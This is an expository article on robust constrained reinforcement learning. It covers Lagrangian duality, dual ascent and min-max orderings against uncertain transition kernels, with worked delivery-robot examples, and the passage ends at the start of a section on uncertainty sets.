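# Worst-case (min-max) Lagrangian methods for safe reinforcement learning under uncertainty

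## Constraints, Lagrange multipliers and uncertain environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the agent may do, such as a ceiling on how often a robot falls over. Worst-case Lagrangian methods are techniques for respecting such limits when nobody knows exactly how the environment will respond. They combine Lagrange multipliers, which set how heavily breaking a constraint is penalised, with robust optimisation, which evaluates a decision by its outcome in the least favourable of a set of plausible environments.

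### The constrained problem

Both ideas build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition kernel $P$, which gives the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the most general definition, in which a policy may depend on the whole history. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and uses the same rule at every step.

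Each step incurs a cost $c_0(s,a)$, and the discounted cost of a policy is

$$J_0(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_0(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ gives later costs less weight. The discounted sum equals the expected total cost of an episode that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step.

A constrained MDP adds a second cost $c_1$, for safety, with its own discounted total $J_1(\pi)$ and a limit $b$:

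$$\min_\pi J_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_1(\pi)\le b.$$

The agent minimises a cost throughout, and the adversary, when there is one, maximises it. Many papers have the agent maximise a reward instead. A reward is a negative cost, so switching between the two conventions swaps minima and maxima without changing any result.

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a river. The footbridge route takes 10 minutes, but the robot slips into the water on 4% of crossings. The road route takes 20 minutes and has no slips. Here $J_0$ is the expected travel time in minutes and $J_1$ is the probability of a slip (each trip is short enough to ignore discounting). The operator tolerates slips on at most 1% of trips, so $b=0.01$. Always taking the footbridge would exceed this limit. The best policy chooses the footbridge at random with probability 0.25, which gives a slip rate of exactly 1% and an average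 time of 17.5 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for always taking the road.

This limit applies to an average, so it allows individual bad trips if they are rare enough. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of seven common ways to write a safety requirement. Others require safety at every step, or with probability one. The average form is popular because the safety cost has the same structure as the objective, which makes the two easy to add together. It is also flexible. If $c_1$ equals 1 whenever the agent is outside a safe region and 0 otherwise, then $J_1$ is the expected discounted time spent outside. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that if $c_1$ equals 1 only when the agent enters an irreversible failure state, $J_1$ is roughly the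 probability of failure.

### Putting a price on violations

A designer could replace the constraint with a fixed penalty, in minutes, for every slip. The robot's best choice is then always the footbridge if the penalty is below 250 minutes and always the road if it is above 250, and no penalty singles out the one-in-four policy. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that no simple relation connects the size of a hand-set penalty to the resulting probability of staying safe, and that a large penalty can produce an agent that stays safe by never completing its task.

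The Lagrangian keeps the limit $b$ and turns the penalty into a variable, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_0(\pi)+\lambda\,(J_1(\pi)-b).$$

Fix a policy and let $\lambda$ rise as far as it likes. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and $L$ grows without bound. If the policy keeps the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, the best choice is $\lambda=0$ (or any $\lambda$, if the bracket is exactly zero), and $L$ equals $J_0(\pi)$. Maximising over $\lambda$ therefore gives back the original problem, with an infinite cost on every forbidden policy:

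$$p^*=\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge0}L(\pi,\lambda).$$

This is the primal problem. The dual problem has the same ingredients in the other order:

$$d^*=\max_{\lambda\ge0}g(\lambda),\qquad g(\lambda)=\min_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The dual is attractive because, for a fixed $\lambda$, computing $g(\lambda)$ means solving an ordinary MDP with cost $c_0+\lambda c_1$ and no safety constraint. The function $g$ is also concave in $\lambda$ for any set of policies, since it is a minimum of straight lines, one for each policy. With a single safety limit, maximizing $g$ requires searching over only one number.

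That peak, $d^*$, may be lower than $p^*$, the optimal value of the original problem. For any policy that stays within the limit, $L(\pi,\lambda)\le J_0(\pi)$, so $g(\lambda)$ can never exceed $p^*$. This is weak duality, and it always holds. The difference $p^*-d^*$ is the duality gap, and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

For the robot, the footbridge line is $10+0.03\lambda$ and the road line is $20-0.01\lambda$. They cross at $\lambda=250$, where both equal 17.5 minutes. This is also the primal optimum, so there is no duality gap. If the operator forbids random choices, the only permitted policy left is the road, and $p^*$ rises to 20 minutes. The dual is unchanged because its two lines come from the two non-random policies. The result is a gap of 2.5 minutes, which arises because the ban removes the policies that mix the two routes.

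An operator may have good reasons to ban randomized policies. For example, Grand-Clément mentions the difficulty of explaining to doctors why a treatment rule makes random choices. But the ban reduces performance, and the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

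One more condition recurs in almost every duality theorem. Slater's condition requires some policy $\bar\pi$ that keeps the limit with room to spare, $J_1(\bar\pi)<b$. Its practical use is to stop the price from running off to infinity. When strong duality holds, the best multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_0(\bar\pi)-p^*}{b-J_1(\bar\pi)}.$$

For the robot, with the road as $\bar\pi$, the bound is $2.5/0.01=250$, which is exact in this case. If even the safest policy barely meets the limit, the denominator is tiny and the multiplier may be very large.

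### Why the gap is zero when the environment is known

The robot makes only one decision, but when an agent acts over many steps, strong duality is much less obvious, because $J_0$ and $J_1$ are not convex functions of the policy. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, one for each step, so averaging two policies does not average their costs. For example, if one policy turns left at every junction and another turns right at every junction, averaging their action probabilities in each state produces an agent that often turns left and then right, and ends up in streets that neither policy visits.

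The way out is to describe a policy by where it takes the agent. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\left[q_0(s,a)+\gamma\,q_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 q_2(s,a)+\cdots\right],$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to one. The argument then has four steps.

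1. **Costs are linear in occupancy.** Each cost is a weighted sum of the frequencies, $J_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)$. The products of action probabilities have vanished into $d^\pi$. (Kushwaha and colleagues leave out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which matters when setting $b$.)

2. **The achievable occupancies form a convex set.** A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Occupancies must be nonnegative and must balance: the frequency of being in a state equals the frequency of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. With $\mu$ for the distribution of the initial state,
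$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$
These equations are linear, so an average of two solutions is again a solution. Conversely, every nonnegative solution belongs to a real stationary policy, the one with $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. (In states of zero frequency, any rule will do.) This is the right way to average the left-turner and the right-turner. At a junction that only the left-turner reaches, the averaged policy turns left every time.

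3. **The best achievable cost is convex in the limit.** Write $v(b)$ for the lowest $J_0$ under limit $b$. Take the best occupancies for two different limits and average them. By steps 1 and 2 the average is achievable, it meets the average of the two limits, and it costs the average of the two costs. So $v$ at the midpoint is at most the average of $v$ at the ends, and the same holds for any other weighting.

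4. **The slope of that curve is the price.** A convex curve has a straight line that touches it at $b$ and lies nowhere above it. Slater's condition rules out a vertical line. Call the slope $-\lambda^*$. Every policy satisfies $J_0(\pi)\ge v(J_1(\pi))\ge v(b)-\lambda^*(J_1(\pi)-b)$. Rearranged, this is $L(\pi,\lambda^*)\ge v(b)=p^*$ for all $\pi$, so the dual reaches at least $p^*$. Weak duality forbids more, and the gap is zero.

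Step 4 also shows that the multiplier measures how fast the optimal value $v(b)$ improves as the limit $b$ is loosened. For the robot, $v(b)=20-250b$ for limits up to 4%, so raising the slip limit by one percentage point within that range saves 2.5 minutes a trip.

The classical form of this result is due to Eitan Altman, who derived the dual linear program for countable state spaces and proved that there is no duality gap in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998). Discounted cost is a special case. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) trace the linear program over occupancies to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. For a finite MDP with a known kernel, that program is a complete solution method. It minimises a linear cost subject to the balance equations and one extra inequality for safety, and the policy can be computed from the resulting occupancies.

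Twenty years later Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, carried the argument over to the continuous states and actions of modern reinforcement learning, for bounded costs and under Slater's condition. Their proof goes through the convexity of $v$, as in steps 3 and 4. They also asked what happens when the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, which cannot represent every possible rule. Suppose that for every policy there is some $\theta$ whose action probabilities differ from it, in any state, by at most $\epsilon$ in total. Occupancies then differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the optimal value $d^*_\theta$ of the network's dual problem satisfies

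$$p^*\le d^*_\theta\le p^*+\left(B_0+\lambda^*_\epsilon B_1\right)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B_1$ bound the sizes of the two costs and $\lambda^*_\epsilon$ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. So the error shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$. The constants deserve a look, though. At $\gamma=0.99$ the last factor is $100\epsilon$, and a tight safety limit makes $\lambda^*_\epsilon$ large as well. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues concede a further weakness themselves: policy networks in common use output only a mean, and sometimes a variance, so they cannot approximate arbitrary distributions over actions at all. For those networks the theorem gives no small $\epsilon$.

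### Finding the price by dual ascent

In reinforcement learning the agent does not know $P$ and has to learn from experience, so it cannot just solve the linear program. Zero duality gap suggests a different procedure, dual ascent, which climbs the concave function $g$:

1. Hold $\lambda_k$ fixed and run any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the combined cost $c_0+\lambda_k c_1$. Call the resulting policy $\pi_{k+1}$.
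2. Measure its safety cost and update the price, $\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_1(\pi_{k+1})-b)\}$, with a step size $\eta>0$.

If the policy breaks the limit the price goes up, and if the policy has safety to spare the price comes down. The update is a genuine ascent step because the amount of violation, $J_1(\pi_{k+1})-b$, is the slope of $g$ at $\lambda_k$ whenever $\pi_{k+1}$ is the exact minimiser. (Where several policies tie, $g$ has a kink, and the violation of any one of them serves as a slope.)

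An exact minimiser is hard for a learning algorithm to find, so Paternain, Chamon and colleagues assume only that the first step comes within $\delta$ of the minimum for every value of the multiplier. Dual ascent then brings the dual value within $\varepsilon$ of $p^*$, up to errors from $\delta$, the step size and the network, in a number of rounds that grows like $1/\varepsilon$. They tested this on a grid world with two bridges, where the short path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. With an exact shortest-path solver in the first step, the gap effectively vanished. It shrank more slowly when they replaced the full solve with a single policy-gradient step (a small adjustment of the policy in the direction that lowers its estimated cost). In both cases the agent ended up using the safe bridge. When they made the policy very coarse, by forcing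 large blocks of neighbouring cells to share one rule, the agent failed to learn a successful route.

The convergence result concerns the value of the dual and doesn't guarantee that the last round's policy is safe. At the optimal multiplier, $\lambda^* = 250$, the delivery robot's two routes give the same Lagrangian value, so "always take the footbridge" minimises the Lagrangian even though it makes the robot slip four times as often as allowed. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* identifies this as a flaw in finding $\lambda^*$ and then solving one ordinary MDP, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimum, while the constrained problem may need a random one. In the post's simulation of one state and two actions, the policy keeps jumping between its two extremes when $\lambda$ changes slowly and the policy quickly, as in most of the two-speed algorithms in the literature.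 Reversing the speeds makes the policy settle.

The jumping is less damaging than it looks if the agent keeps its old policies. With $\eta=1000$, dual ascent on the robot raises the multiplier by 30 after each footbridge round and lowers it by 10 after each road round, so once the multiplier is near 250 there is about one footbridge round for every three road rounds. The policy from any single round is either too risky or too slow. But a mixed policy, which picks one of those rounds' policies at random at the start of each trip and follows it to the end, takes the footbridge on a quarter of trips, which is optimal.

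### When the environment is uncertain

All of this assumes a single kernel $P$, which in practice is estimated from past data or taken from a simulator. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, objected that common practice ignores the errors in such estimates, even though the optimal policy can be quite sensitive to them. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, make the same point and call estimation errors a limiting factor in applying Markov decision processes to real problems.

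A safety constraint makes the sensitivity worse. Whenever the optimal multiplier is positive, the optimal policy uses up its whole allowance, $J_1=b$, because otherwise it could accept more risk to improve the objective. This leaves no margin for error. Suppose the simulator's 4% slip rate came from dry weather, and the footbridge's slip rate is 10% on frosty mornings. On those mornings, the policy that was optimal and exactly met the safety limit in the simulator puts the robot in the river on 2.5% of trips. The optimisation was correct, but the constraint didn't cover frost.

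A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of plausible kernels and judges each policy by its worst-case cost. With $J_i(\pi,P)$ for the cost of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$, the problem is

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;J_0(\pi,P).$$

Iyengar describes this as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the worst kernel for that policy. The game's difficulty depends heavily on the shape of $\mathcal{U}$.

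A robust constrained MDP applies the same test to the safety limit:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_0(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_1(\pi,P)\le b.$$

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) is an early statement of the problem. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) write it in this cost form in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. The problem reduces to the constrained MDP if $\mathcal{U}$ contains a single kernel, and to the robust MDP if the constraint is removed.

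The two maxima are taken separately, so they may occur at different kernels. Suppose the robot's uncertainty set contains a frosty day and a mild day. On the frosty day, the footbridge has a 10% slip rate and the roads are clear. On the mild day, the slip rate is 4%, but roadworks make the road route take 25 minutes. The safety constraint is stricter on the frosty day, when it limits the robot to using the footbridge on at most one trip in ten. Under that limit, the worst-case average travel time is 23.5 minutes, which occurs on the day with roadworks. The robot therefore has to plan for both frost and roadworks, even though no day in the set has both.

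The Lagrangian therefore adds minutes from one environment to multiplier-weighted slips from another. Kitamura and colleagues explain that this sum is in general no longer the cost of any ordinary MDP, and that no single occupancy measure describes both terms. The first step of the zero-gap proof therefore no longer works, and strong duality can fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proposes a method for this situation.

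## Who chooses first: the order of minimisation and maximisation

A robust constrained MDP involves several choices, and its value can depend on their order. In a nested expression such as $\min_\pi\max_P$, the outer choice comes first and the inner choice may depend on it. Whoever chooses later knows the earlier choice, and so does at least as well as they would by choosing first.

### Building the problem one level at a time

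With a known kernel there is one choice, $\min_\pi J_0(\pi,P)$, and the agent makes it with full knowledge of the environment.

A disturbance adds a second level, $\min_\pi\max_P J_0(\pi,P)$. This is the robust MDP, in which the adversary chooses the kernel knowing the policy's probabilities but not how its random draws will turn out. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) sets up the problem this way.

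A similar question of order arises at every step within an episode. In *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), the disturbance may react to the agent's control signal but may not use the signal's future values. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also has the agent act before the disturbance, so an action is safe only if it is safe against every disturbance that could follow.

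The Lagrange multiplier is the third level:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\big[J_0(\pi,P)+\lambda\,(J_1(\pi,P)-b)\big].$$

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, minimise over the policy first, then maximise over the transition kernel $P$ and finally over the multiplier $\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ comes last, only policies that are safe under every kernel have a finite value. The two maximisations can be swapped, since both orders give the maximum over all pairs $(P, \lambda)$. Moving $\lambda$ ahead of the policy can change the value, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* deals with cases where it does.

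The fourth level concerns the safe region $S_\psi$, which is defined by the parameters $\psi$. When the safety cost counts the time spent outside $S_\psi$, it also depends on $\psi$ and is written $J_1(\pi,P,\psi)$. $\psi$ is one of the adversary's choices if the boundary is uncertain, and one of the agent's if a designer sets the boundary.

### Putting the disturbance first

Suppose the boundary is uncertain, and write $F(\pi,P,\psi)$ for the Lagrangian, with $\lambda$ either fixed or maximised together with $\psi$. One way to arrange the levels is

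$$D=\max_{P}\;\min_\pi\;\max_\psi\;F(\pi,P,\psi).$$

This is a general scheme and not the formulation of any particular paper. The robust value, in which the policy comes first, is

$$R=\min_\pi\;\max_{P,\,\psi}\;F(\pi,P,\psi).$$

$D$ never exceeds $R$. To see why, pick any kernel $P_0$ and any policy $\pi_0$. Then

$$\min_\pi\max_\psi F(\pi,P_0,\psi)\;\le\;\max_\psi F(\pi_0,P_0,\psi)\;\le\;\max_{P,\,\psi}F(\pi_0,P,\psi).$$

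The first step holds because $\pi_0$ is one of the policies in the minimum, and the second because $P_0$ is one of the kernels in the maximum. The left-hand end doesn't involve $\pi_0$ and the right-hand end doesn't involve $P_0$, so the inequality between them still holds when we maximise the left over $P_0$ and minimise the right over $\pi_0$. This gives $D \le R$, since the maximum on the left is $D$ and the minimum on the right is $R$.

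When $F$ includes the maximisation over $\lambda$, a finite $R$ means that one policy is safe under every kernel, while a finite $D$ means only that each kernel has a safe policy, which may depend on the kernel. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) makes this dependence explicit in a related game without a safety limit. When nature moves first in that game, the controller's decision rule takes as inputs the current state and the probability distribution that nature has just chosen.

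The delivery robot example shows the difference. With a thermometer, the robot can use the footbridge on 10% of frosty trips and 25% of mild ones, which meets the 1% slip limit on both days. The average trip takes 19 minutes in frost and 21.25 minutes on the mild day, which has roadworks, so $D=21.25$. A robot without a thermometer needs one policy for both days, and $R=23.5$. The mild-day policy used to compute $D$ would break the slip limit in frost if it were installed on a robot without a thermometer.

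### What it is worth to know the disturbance

A smaller example separates the effect of order from the effect of randomising. A robot must enter corridor A or corridor B, one of which is blocked. Entering the blocked corridor delays the robot by 4 minutes.

| | B is blocked | A is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter A | 0 | 4 |
| Enter B | 4 | 0 |

If the disturbance comes first, the robot enters the open corridor and pays 0. If the policy comes first and is deterministic, the adversary blocks the corridor it uses and the robot pays 4. Randomising changes both figures:

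| Who may randomise | Disturbance first | Policy first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 4 |
| Only the policy | 0 | 2 |
| Only the disturbance | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

If the robot chooses its corridor by tossing a fair coin, its average loss is 2 wherever the blockage is. The average loss is also 2 if the adversary places the blockage by tossing a fair coin, whichever corridor the robot enters. When both can randomise this way, neither gains from going second, so the order no longer matters.

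The same table shows that order also matters when stating safety conditions. Suppose the entries are safety costs and the limit is 1. Each disturbance has a perfectly safe policy, but every policy has a worst-case safety cost of at least 2. The version of Slater's condition in Bossens and Nitanda requires that for every kernel, some policy stays below the limit by a margin. This example satisfies the condition as literally stated, even though the robust problem has no solution. To guarantee a solution, a condition must fix the policy first and then require it to be safe under every kernel.

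When the choice repeats, a policy can also find out the kernel by experience. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible kernels, one of which holds for the whole episode. In cost form, the agent chooses between two actions at every other step. One leads to a good state and the other to a bad state that costs 1, and either way the agent then returns to the start. The kernel determines which action is the good one. The best stationary policy tosses a coin every time, and its expected cost is

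$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma^2)},$$

or about 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A policy with memory tosses the coin once. If it reaches the good state it repeats that action forever, and otherwise it switches to the other one. Its expected cost is $\gamma/2=0.45$. This policy comes first in the formal order, yet it obtains most of the benefit of coming second, because the kernel can't change once the agent has identified it.

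*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) has a similar example with long-run average costs. The best stationary policy has an average cost of 0 per step, while a policy that infers the kernel from its first move has an average cost of $-0.5$. A policy that knew the kernel in advance would do no better, because one exploratory move does not affect an average over infinitely many steps.

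Wang and colleagues examined 36 combinations of what the agent and adversary may remember, how the adversary's choices are restricted, and whether the agent may randomise. For each, they asked whether a robust Bellman equation, which breaks the problem into one small problem per state, gives the right value. It fails in five, all of which let the agent's choices depend on more information than the adversary's can. For example, the agent may use the full history while the adversary's transition kernel never changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the equation's validity depends on the agent being unable to learn about the adversary. For a designer, this means judging whether the real disturbance stays constant long enough to identify, as a worn wheel probably does but gusts of wind may not.

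### When the policy and the kernel can be swapped

Sion's minimax theorem is the standard tool for swapping a minimum and a maximum. Let $x$ and $y$ range over convex sets, at least one of them compact (closed and bounded, in finite dimensions). If $f(x,y)$ is continuous, convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, then $\min_x\max_y f=\max_y\min_x f$. Somewhat weaker conditions are enough. The corridor example meets the conditions stated here when both sides randomise, because the expected cost is linear in each side's probabilities.

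The theorem doesn't apply directly to a robust MDP. Grand-Clément stresses that the discounted return need not have the required shape in the policy and the kernel, even when both range over convex compact sets. He nevertheless proves that

$$\min_\pi\max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_0(\pi,P)=\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\min_\pi J_0(\pi,P)$$

whenever $\mathcal U$ is compact, convex and s-rectangular, which means that the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state. The argument uses Sion's theorem one state at a time:

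1. Take any guess $v(s')$ of the future cost from each state. The cost of acting once in state $s$ and then paying the guessed amount is
$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$
For a fixed kernel this is linear in the action probabilities, and for a fixed policy it is linear in the transition probabilities. Sion's theorem therefore allows the swap within state $s$.

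2. Replace each $v(s)$ by this min-max value and repeat. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a unique solution $v^*$. By the first step, $v^*$ is the same for both orders.

3. Collect the minimising action probabilities from all the states into a policy $\pi^*$, and the maximising transition probabilities into a kernel $P^*$. Rectangularity ensures that $P^*$ belongs to $\mathcal U$. No kernel can make $\pi^*$ cost more than $v^*$, and no policy can cost less than $v^*$ under $P^*$. Both orders therefore have the value $v^*$, averaged over the starting states.

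Under these conditions, memory doesn't help either, and some stationary policy is optimal. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-kernel example because a set of two kernels isn't convex. If the adversary may also choose mixtures of the two, it picks the even mixture, under which both actions lead to the good state half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and the cost is 2.37 whichever side chooses first.

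These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves the same equality for r-rectangular sets, in which the transition probabilities in different states are mixtures of a few shared factors and the adversary chooses each factor separately.

A safety limit can break the equality even when the uncertainty set meets every condition. Suppose the adversary can choose any mixture of the frosty and mild kernels. This set is convex, and it is rectangular because the robot makes only one decision. If the robot chooses its policy first, the value is still 23.5 minutes, because the policy must be safe even under pure frost. If the adversary chooses the kernel first, its best choice is about 11.5% frost, and the robot's best safe reply takes 21.35 minutes. The theorem covers a single cost, but here the multiplier adds the product $\lambda J_1(\pi,P)$, which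 isn't concave in $\lambda$ and $P$ together, and the adversary's side chooses both $\lambda$ and $P$. For a fixed $\lambda$, $c_0+\lambda c_1$ is a single cost, so the swap is valid again.

### Uncertain boundaries and chosen boundaries

Region parameters can be on either side of the game, and the two cases pull in opposite directions.

In the first case, nobody knows exactly where the boundary is. For example, a robot may have to keep away from a cliff edge that a survey locates only to within half a metre. The problem should then maximise over $\psi$. If one possible region lies inside all the others, this maximisation is easy to remove. A state outside any possible region is also outside the smallest one, so the smallest region gives the highest safety cost for every policy and kernel. The maximisation over $\psi$ therefore always has the same answer, and its place in the order does not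 matter. A designer can assume that the cliff edge is as close as the survey allows.

If no possible safe region is contained in all the others, a designer can use the states that all of them share. This is exact when the agent must never leave the safe region, but may be too cautious when the constraint limits the average time spent outside it. Suppose the forbidden area is either the left corridor or the right one, and a policy spends 5% of its time in each. In either case, the policy spends 5% of its time outside the true safe region, but it spends 10% outside the shared region, which excludes both corridors.

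In the second case, a designer draws the boundary, usually inside a larger set of acceptable states, because some acceptable states are unsafe. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two vehicles that are still apart but closing too fast for the brakes to prevent a collision. The designer therefore wants a region that some policy can stay inside forever, whatever the disturbance does. Every policy that stays inside such a region also stays inside any larger region containing it. Enlarging the region thus never raises the best achievable $J_0$ and may lower it, so minimising over $\psi$ favours the largest region that the designer can certify. Without certification, the minimum would be a region containing every state, which no policy can leave.

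*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls the largest such region the maximal robust safe set, and notes that one widely used approach usually certifies only a conservative part of it. The size of the disturbance can matter a lot. In one of Li and colleagues' test problems, an object on a line can accelerate by up to 1 unit in either direction, and a disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.5. Without the disturbance, the object needs a distance of about 0.5 to stop from a speed of 1. If the disturbance pushes it forward, its effective braking is halved and it needs about 1. An object moving towards the boundary at that speed, between 0.5 and 1 away from it, is therefore in the ordinary invariant set but outside the robust one.

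Two papers write out several of these levels in full. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions*, have four. With their signs changed to match a minimising agent, the problem is

$$\min_\psi\;\max_{s\in\partial S_\psi}\;\min_{u}\;\max_{\epsilon}\;(\text{outward speed at } s),$$

where $\partial S_\psi$ is the boundary of the region, $u$ is the control and $\epsilon$ is the disturbance. The designer draws the region, the adversary picks the most dangerous point on its boundary, the controller responds, and the disturbance comes last. If the result is zero or negative, the controller can always stop the state from leaving. If it is positive, no region in the designer's chosen family works. The order of the last two choices happens to be irrelevant in this problem. The outward speed is a sum of separate terms for the control and the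 disturbance, so the best control is the same whatever the disturbance is, and advance knowledge of it would be worthless.

Ma and colleagues have three levels and no disturbance:

$$\min_\psi\;\max_\lambda\;\min_\pi\;L(\pi,\lambda,\psi).$$

Their algorithm implements the order of minimisation and maximisation through different learning speeds. The policy changes fastest, the multiplier more slowly and the region parameters slowest, so that each inner choice has time to adapt to the outer ones. The loss for the region measures only how far the policy violates the safety condition, so it is zero for every valid region and doesn't favour a large one over a small one.

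Confusing the two roles makes the method either too optimistic or too conservative. Minimising over an uncertain boundary assumes that the boundary is as permissive as the evidence allows. If the designer controls the boundary, maximising over it shrinks the permitted region to the smallest one available, which may leave the agent with no permitted policy.

### One adversary or two

Because the objective and the safety limit may have different worst kernels, the adversary can enter the Lagrangian in two ways when the multiplier is fixed. A joint adversary chooses one kernel for the whole sum:

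$$L_{\text{joint}}(\pi,\lambda)=\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\big[J_0(\pi,P)+\lambda\,(J_1(\pi,P)-b)\big].$$

Separate adversaries choose one kernel for each term:

$$L_{\text{sep}}(\pi,\lambda)=\max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_0(\pi,P)+\lambda\Big(\max_{P'\in\mathcal U}J_1(\pi,P')-b\Big).$$

The separate form is always at least as pessimistic as the joint form. For any kernel $P$, $J_0(\pi,P)$ and $J_1(\pi,P)$ are each at most their own maximum over kernels. Since $\lambda\ge0$, adding the first inequality to $\lambda$ times the second shows that the joint expression at $P$ is at most $L_{\text{sep}}$. This holds for every $P$, so $L_{\text{joint}}\le L_{\text{sep}}$. For $\lambda>0$, the two forms are equal exactly when a single kernel is the worst for both costs.

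If $\lambda$ is chosen last, the two forms are equivalent, because maximising either one over $\lambda$ gives the robust constrained problem. But most algorithms hold $\lambda$ fixed while they adjust the policy, so the choice of form matters for them.

In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and van Baar begin with a separate adversary for each cost. Because both costs in reality come from the same trajectory, they then choose one of the two worst kernels, depending on whether performance or safety has priority, and use it to evaluate both costs. The resulting algorithm is simple but protects against the worst case for only one of the costs. If performance has priority, the delivery robot trains on the mild day, when roadworks make its trips slowest. It learns to use the footbridge on 25% of trips, which is too many in frost. If safety has priority, it trains on the frosty day and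 learns the correct 10%, but its estimated travel time of 19 minutes is 4.5 minutes below the true worst case.

Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, objects that this method never protects the agent's combined objective. His robust Lagrangian uses the joint form. In cost terms, the adversary finds the kernel that maximises the expected future value of $c_0+\lambda c_1$, which is an ordinary robust MDP for each $\lambda$. Bossens also objects to how the earlier method finds its kernel, because it trains on the worst case from the beginning, which may be too hard to learn from, and because one mistaken value estimate can abruptly change the transition probabilities everywhere. In his second algorithm, the adversary is a learned model that starts from the estimated kernel and gradually becomes harsher.

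The joint form keeps the adversary realistic, since it never combines frost with roadworks, but it protects the sum and not the limit. Suppose the Lagrange multiplier is 300 minutes per slip. The robot's best reply to a joint adversary is to use the footbridge on about 22% of trips, which gives both days the same sum. If the adversary then picks the mild day, the measured slip rate is 0.87%, which is within the limit. Dual ascent therefore lowers the multiplier, even though the same policy slips on 2.2% of frosty trips. With separate adversaries, dual ascent would use the slip rate in frost and raise the multiplier.

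Some methods keep the worst cases separate. Bossens describes R3C, which combines the worst objective and the worst safety cost from a handful of simulators, and Bossens and Nitanda list another method that solves a separate inner problem for each. A compromise is to train the policy against the joint adversary but update the multiplier using the worst kernel for safety alone. In the robot example, with small steps, the multiplier would then hover around 375 minutes per slip. The policy would alternate between using the footbridge on about 18% of trips and never using it, and a mixed policy over those rounds would use it on the correct 10%.

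## What the adversary is allowed to do

A worst-case guarantee covers only the environments in the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$. If the set is too small, it omits real conditions, such as frost that makes a robot slip. If it is too large, it includes environments so difficult that no useful policy stays within the safety limit.

### Sets of kernels

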